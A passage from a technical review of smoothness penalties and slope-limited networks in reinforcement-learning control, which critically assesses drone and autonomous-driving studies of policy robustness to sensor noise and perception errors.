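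Fluctuating errors of ordinary size do little harm in this example. An error of 1 m/s² that lasts 0.1 seconds changes the speed by 0.1 m/s, and the next error is as likely to cancel it as to add to it. Passengers would notice the jitter, but it would hardly change where the car stops.

### Penalties on changes in the action

The best-known smoothness penalty is CAPS, short for "Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness", which Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. It leaves the critic alone and subtracts two terms from the actor's objective $J$:

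$$J^{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T \big\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\big\| - \lambda_S \big\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\big\|, \qquad \bar s_t \sim \mathcal{N}(s_t, \sigma)$$

The temporal term compares the actions in two consecutive states. The spatial term compares the action in a state with the action in a random state nearby, and $\sigma$ should reflect the expected measurement noise. The weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ set the strength of the two terms. In the same year, Shen and colleagues published a smooth-policy regulariser with only a spatial penalty. It uses the nearby state where the action differs most instead of a random one, much like the search in SA-DQN. *L2C2* (2022) also compares nearby states but adjusts how near they must be to the current state.

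The temporal term can't tell jitter from a necessary reaction. Suppose a policy has slope $k$, the true gap shrinks by $d$ per step, and the errors are independent. The average squared change in the action is then

$$k^2\,(d^2 + 2\sigma^2).$$

On the steep ramp, with $d = 2$ m and $\sigma = 0.5$ m, this quantity is 4 × (4 + 0.5) = 18, of which 16 comes from the car's real approach to the queue. Penalising it would mostly discourage prompt braking. The spatial term depends only on the slope and the assumed noise, so it is more relevant to sensing errors.

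Mysore and colleagues first tested CAPS on a toy problem in which the ideal action equals the distance to a goal. Ordinary agents learned something close to an on-off switch and oscillated around the goal, while agents with CAPS came much closer to the ideal straight line. On four simulated control tasks, CAPS reduced high-frequency movement for all four learning algorithms tested. Average reward rose for every algorithm on the walking "ant", but fell for three of the four on a pendulum because the smoother agents took longer to reach their goal.

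The main test used a real quadrotor drone. The pilot commands a rate of rotation, and the network has to match it. Neuroflight, an earlier network, learned from an elaborate reward designed to produce smooth flight. Each of the other rows is an average over ten networks. A lower jitter score means less high-frequency movement in the motor commands.

| Training | Tracking error (deg/s) | Current (A) | Jitter score |
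|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the drone's current by almost 80%, but the drone followed its commands less accurately. Every network trained with CAPS could fly safely. Only a handful of Neuroflight's networks could, because in the others oscillations overheated the motors or made the drone unflyable. Jitter itself causes these failures in a drone, but a car's brakes and body absorb much more of it, and cars mostly crash for other reasons.

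*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drops the spatial term, citing the CAPS experiments as evidence that the temporal term matters more for smooth actions. The drone flights suggest the opposite, since the spatial penalty alone gave a jitter score one-third as high as the temporal penalty alone. The paper's method, Grad-CAPS, penalises changes in the rate at which the action changes, so a car could brake harder and harder without a penalty if it did so steadily. The method does not refer to sensing errors.

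Both kinds of penalty need tuning. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (2024) notes that a policy may do very little if the penalty is too large, while a penalty that is too small may have no effect. According to *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier studies found that adding the penalty to the reward instead of the actor's objective can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse.

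Cheng and colleagues avoid the bias against prompt reactions by matching changes in the action to recorded ones instead of shrinking them. For a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, they minimise

$$\big\|\pi(s) - a\big\|^2 + \big\|\nabla_s\pi(s)\,\dot s - \dot a\big\|^2,$$

where $\dot s$ and $\dot a$ are the recorded changes from one step to the next. If the recorded driver braked suddenly, the policy may do so too. They report better performance and robustness on standard collections of simulated robot and navigation tasks, but these don't include traffic.

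*Image-Based Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Car Racing* (2022) applied CAPS to a small racing car steered by camera. Together with a network that translates between simulated and real images, CAPS cut the average lap time by 21.8%. Smoother control evidently let the car go faster, but lap times don't show how often it would crash at a given level of noise.

### Networks with a limited slope

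A penalty discourages steep responses but doesn't rule them out. Some researchers instead build a limit into the network. A network is a chain of layers, so its sensitivity can't exceed the product of the layers' sensitivities. *TACO* (2025), a method for aerobatic drones, uses this to bound the whole policy $h$:

$$\frac{\|h(s_1) - h(s_2)\|}{\|s_1 - s_2\|} \le k^{L}\,\|K_i\|\,\|K_o\|$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $k$ is the largest sensitivity allowed in each layer, and $K_i$ and $K_o$ rescale the inputs and outputs. If a three-layer braking policy divides the gap by 100 m and multiplies its output by 8 m/s², setting $k = 1$ limits the slope to 0.08 m/s² per metre. The gap would then have to shrink by at least 100 m for the car to go from no braking to full braking. To allow the steep ramp from the example, $k$ would have to be about 2.9.

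The same limit everywhere is wasteful, because a policy may need to be steep near a queue and flat on an open road. Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, let the limit vary with the state. Their network divides its output by its own slope and multiplies the result by a learned limit $K(s)$:

$$\pi(s) = K(s)\,\frac{f(s)}{\|\nabla_s f(s)\| + \varepsilon}$$

Here $f$ is an ordinary network and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training also penalises large values of $K(s)$, so the policy becomes steep only where the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. Song and colleagues report significantly smoother actions than with an ordinary network.

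The successor, from Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LipsNet++*, treats the noise and the steepness of the policy as separate causes of jitter. One layer breaks recent observations $X$ down into slow and fast fluctuations by a Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, scales each frequency by a learned factor in $H$, and transforms the result back:

$$\hat X = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(H \odot \mathcal{F}(X)\big)$$

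The policy then acts on $\hat X$, and training penalises the policy's slope, $\|\nabla\pi\|$. Like the Kalman filter, the Fourier layer doesn't help against a lasting error, because a constant error and a constant gap both have zero frequency and the layer can't separate them.

Filtering also causes delay. Averaging five readings taken 0.1 seconds apart reduces a random error of 0.5 m to about 0.2 m, but the average describes the situation 0.2 seconds ago. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, it overstates the gap by 4 m. A policy that trains with the filter can learn to allow for this, but one that trains without it may fail when the filter is added. Mysore and colleagues applied several standard filters to the output of a network that had trained without them. Some caused slight oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control.

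LipsNet++ also drove a real miniature vehicle. Song and colleagues present this test as a video, which shows smooth control but not a lower failure rate.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, a 2024 study of a simulated pendulum, provides better evidence that limiting a policy's slope can prevent failures. Under adversarial attack, an ordinary policy couldn't keep the pendulum upright, while a policy with a limited slope kept it upright with only minor oscillations. Robustness rose as the limit tightened. But the best policy for swinging a pendulum up is not smooth, so a very tight limit probably excludes every good policy. Emergency braking is similar, because the best response changes abruptly once a gentle stop is no longer possible.

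### Noise tests with driving policies

*Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test on a full-sized car. The car drove through a real intersection, but for legal reasons the other vehicles and the traffic lights existed only in the SUMO simulator. The researchers added Gaussian noise at seven levels, from none to a standard deviation of 0.30 m in the other vehicles' positions, 0.30 m/s in their speeds and 8.4 degrees in their headings. The car made one left turn at each level.

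The distributions of steering and acceleration hardly changed up to noise level 3, half the maximum. Above that, the steering angle varied more and the car's body began to sway. Guan and colleagues consider the policy robust because these movements stayed within reasonable bounds. They don't report collisions by noise level, and seven turns would be too few to estimate a collision rate.

Their driving software also includes a safety shield. It predicts the next five steps, or half a second, and if an action would lead to a collision, replaces it with the nearest safe action. Even a policy that responded badly to noise might therefore have completed the turns.

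*Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* counted collisions over 100 one-minute motorway scenarios at each noise level. With position errors of up to 10%, its policy slowed slightly but never crashed. Errors of up to 5% hardly changed its average speed, though speeds varied more between scenarios as the noise grew.

With accurate readings, the policy crashed in 11 of 400 scenarios without the study's hand-written safety rules and in none with them. One rule forbids a lane change if the vehicle behind in the new lane is faster. The noise affected only positions, so this rule still used exact speeds. The researchers never tested the policy under noise with the rules disabled, so the absence of collisions under noise is better evidence for the rules than for the policy.

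In a more recent study without such a safety layer, noise did lead to more safety violations. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, replayed recorded traffic in a simulator where the other vehicles could react. They compared constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard algorithm that maximises reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit, with SRPL, which adds a second network to estimate how likely a collision or a departure from the road is at different points within the next 60 steps. The policy receives these probabilities along with the sensor readings.

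The test added Gaussian noise to the simulated lidar's 120 distance readings, which are scaled so that 1 represents 50 m. A noise level of 0.01 therefore means a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and 0.1 means 5 m. Both policies had trained on accurate readings, and each drove 500 scenarios at each noise level. CPO's average safety cost rose from about 2 to over 10 even at relatively low noise, while the cost with SRPL stayed below 3.

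Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute this to steadier actions. In 100 observations at each noise level, SRPL's actions varied less than CPO's, by 3.5 percentage points at 0.01 and by 79.7 points at 0.1. If CPO's cost had already risen sharply at 0.01, a difference of 3.5 points could hardly explain it. The observations also came from different traffic situations, and a policy that acts much the same in all of them will show little variation whether or not it resists noise.

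The safety cost is not a crash rate, either. It adds 2 points for every step in which the car is in a collision or off the road, so a long excursion onto the verge costs more than a brief impact. The results with accurate readings show how misleading this can be:

| 1,000 scenarios, accurate readings | CPO | CPO with SRPL |
|---|---|---|
| Average safety cost | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| Left the road | 16% | 21% |
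| Reached the destination | 88% | 82% |

With SRPL, the cost was lower even though the car left the road more often. Under noise, the difference in cost is large enough that SRPL probably did prevent serious trouble, but there may have been fewer violations, shorter ones or both. SRPL gives the policy a forecast of danger and isn't a smoothness method, so the steadier actions may be a by-product.

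None of these three studies varied the smoothness of a policy and counted crashes under noise. EneAD gave a smoother ride, but there were no crashes in its comparison, so it doesn't show whether smoother policies crash less often.

### Fluctuating noise and real perception errors

The random errors in these tests differ from those of a real detector in size, in duration and in what they can hide.

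| Test | Size of the errors | Can a vehicle disappear? | Can an error last? | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Up to 0.30 m and 0.30 m/s (standard deviation) | No | No | Yes |
| *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy* | Up to 10% of the distance | No | No, new error at each step | Yes |
| Keswani and Bhattacharyya | 0.5 to 5 m per lidar beam in the action test | Not as a whole | Apparently not | No |

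The errors in the intersection test are small. The 2 m/s speed error in the lane-change example is nearly seven times the largest standard deviation that Guan and colleagues used. Errors of 10% of the distance are more demanding, at 4.2 m for a vehicle 42 m away, but they are drawn afresh at every step, so successive errors partly cancel.

Noise on separate lidar beams can also cancel within a single reading. If a vehicle reflects four beams with independent errors of 0.5 m, their average is off by only about 0.25 m. At the higher noise level, the main danger may be false alarms. If all 120 beams point at open road, the shortest reading will typically be about 37 m instead of 50 m, as if there were an obstacle. A real detector that misses a vehicle makes the opposite error, and all evidence of the vehicle disappears at once.

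Smoothness offers almost no protection against a missed vehicle. Suppose the queue disappears from the readings while the car is braking, and the software reports an empty road as a gap of 200 m. Every policy in the braking example then stops braking, because all three ramps end long before 200 m. At 20 m/s, each missed frame of 0.1 seconds adds at most 2 m to the stopping distance. The car with 3 m to spare can still stop in time after one missed frame, but perhaps not after two. A miss of twenty frames, the average length in the earlier example of a detector with long gaps, would add at most 40 m.

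Neither CAPS nor the slope penalty gives a policy any memory, so when a queue disappears from the observations, the policy can't use earlier observations of it. The filter in LipsNet++ uses past observations and might bridge a short gap in detection. For a longer gap, it would have to distinguish a missed queue from a road that has cleared. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they tested only Gaussian noise and have yet to try more realistic sensor errors.

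### Driving on a detector's output

In *MTA-RL* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues tested a policy on the output of a trained perception network. The network combines data from three cameras and a lidar, all simulated in CARLA. It estimates the car's position in its lane, the distances to the vehicle ahead, pedestrians, traffic lights and stop signs, and whether the car must stop for a hazard. An SAC policy receives only these estimates and the car's own speed and last commands. The network therefore determines the duration and pattern of the errors, which can include missed hazards.

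On its test images, the network's average error was 0.011 for the distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.236 for the distance to a pedestrian. The units aren't stated, but if they are metres, the error for the vehicle ahead is about a centimetre, far smaller than in most real systems.

Each policy made 270 drives, 30 at each of three traffic densities in each of three towns. The new policy crashed in 37 drives. Roach, an older policy that receives exact information from the simulator, crashed in 24, but it also drove a shorter distance. If the distances are in metres, the new policy had 0.42 collisions per kilometre and Roach had 0.34, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two policies also had different training algorithms and rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of perception errors. Isolating it would require the new policy to drive the same routes with exact values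 in place of the network's estimates.

*MTA-RL* penalises changes in steering from one step to the next, but not changes in braking. Chen and colleagues retrained the policy without another part of the reward, which encourages early braking for lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The car then covered less distance between violations in all three towns. They didn't retrain the policy without the steering penalty, so they didn't measure how smoother steering affects collisions.
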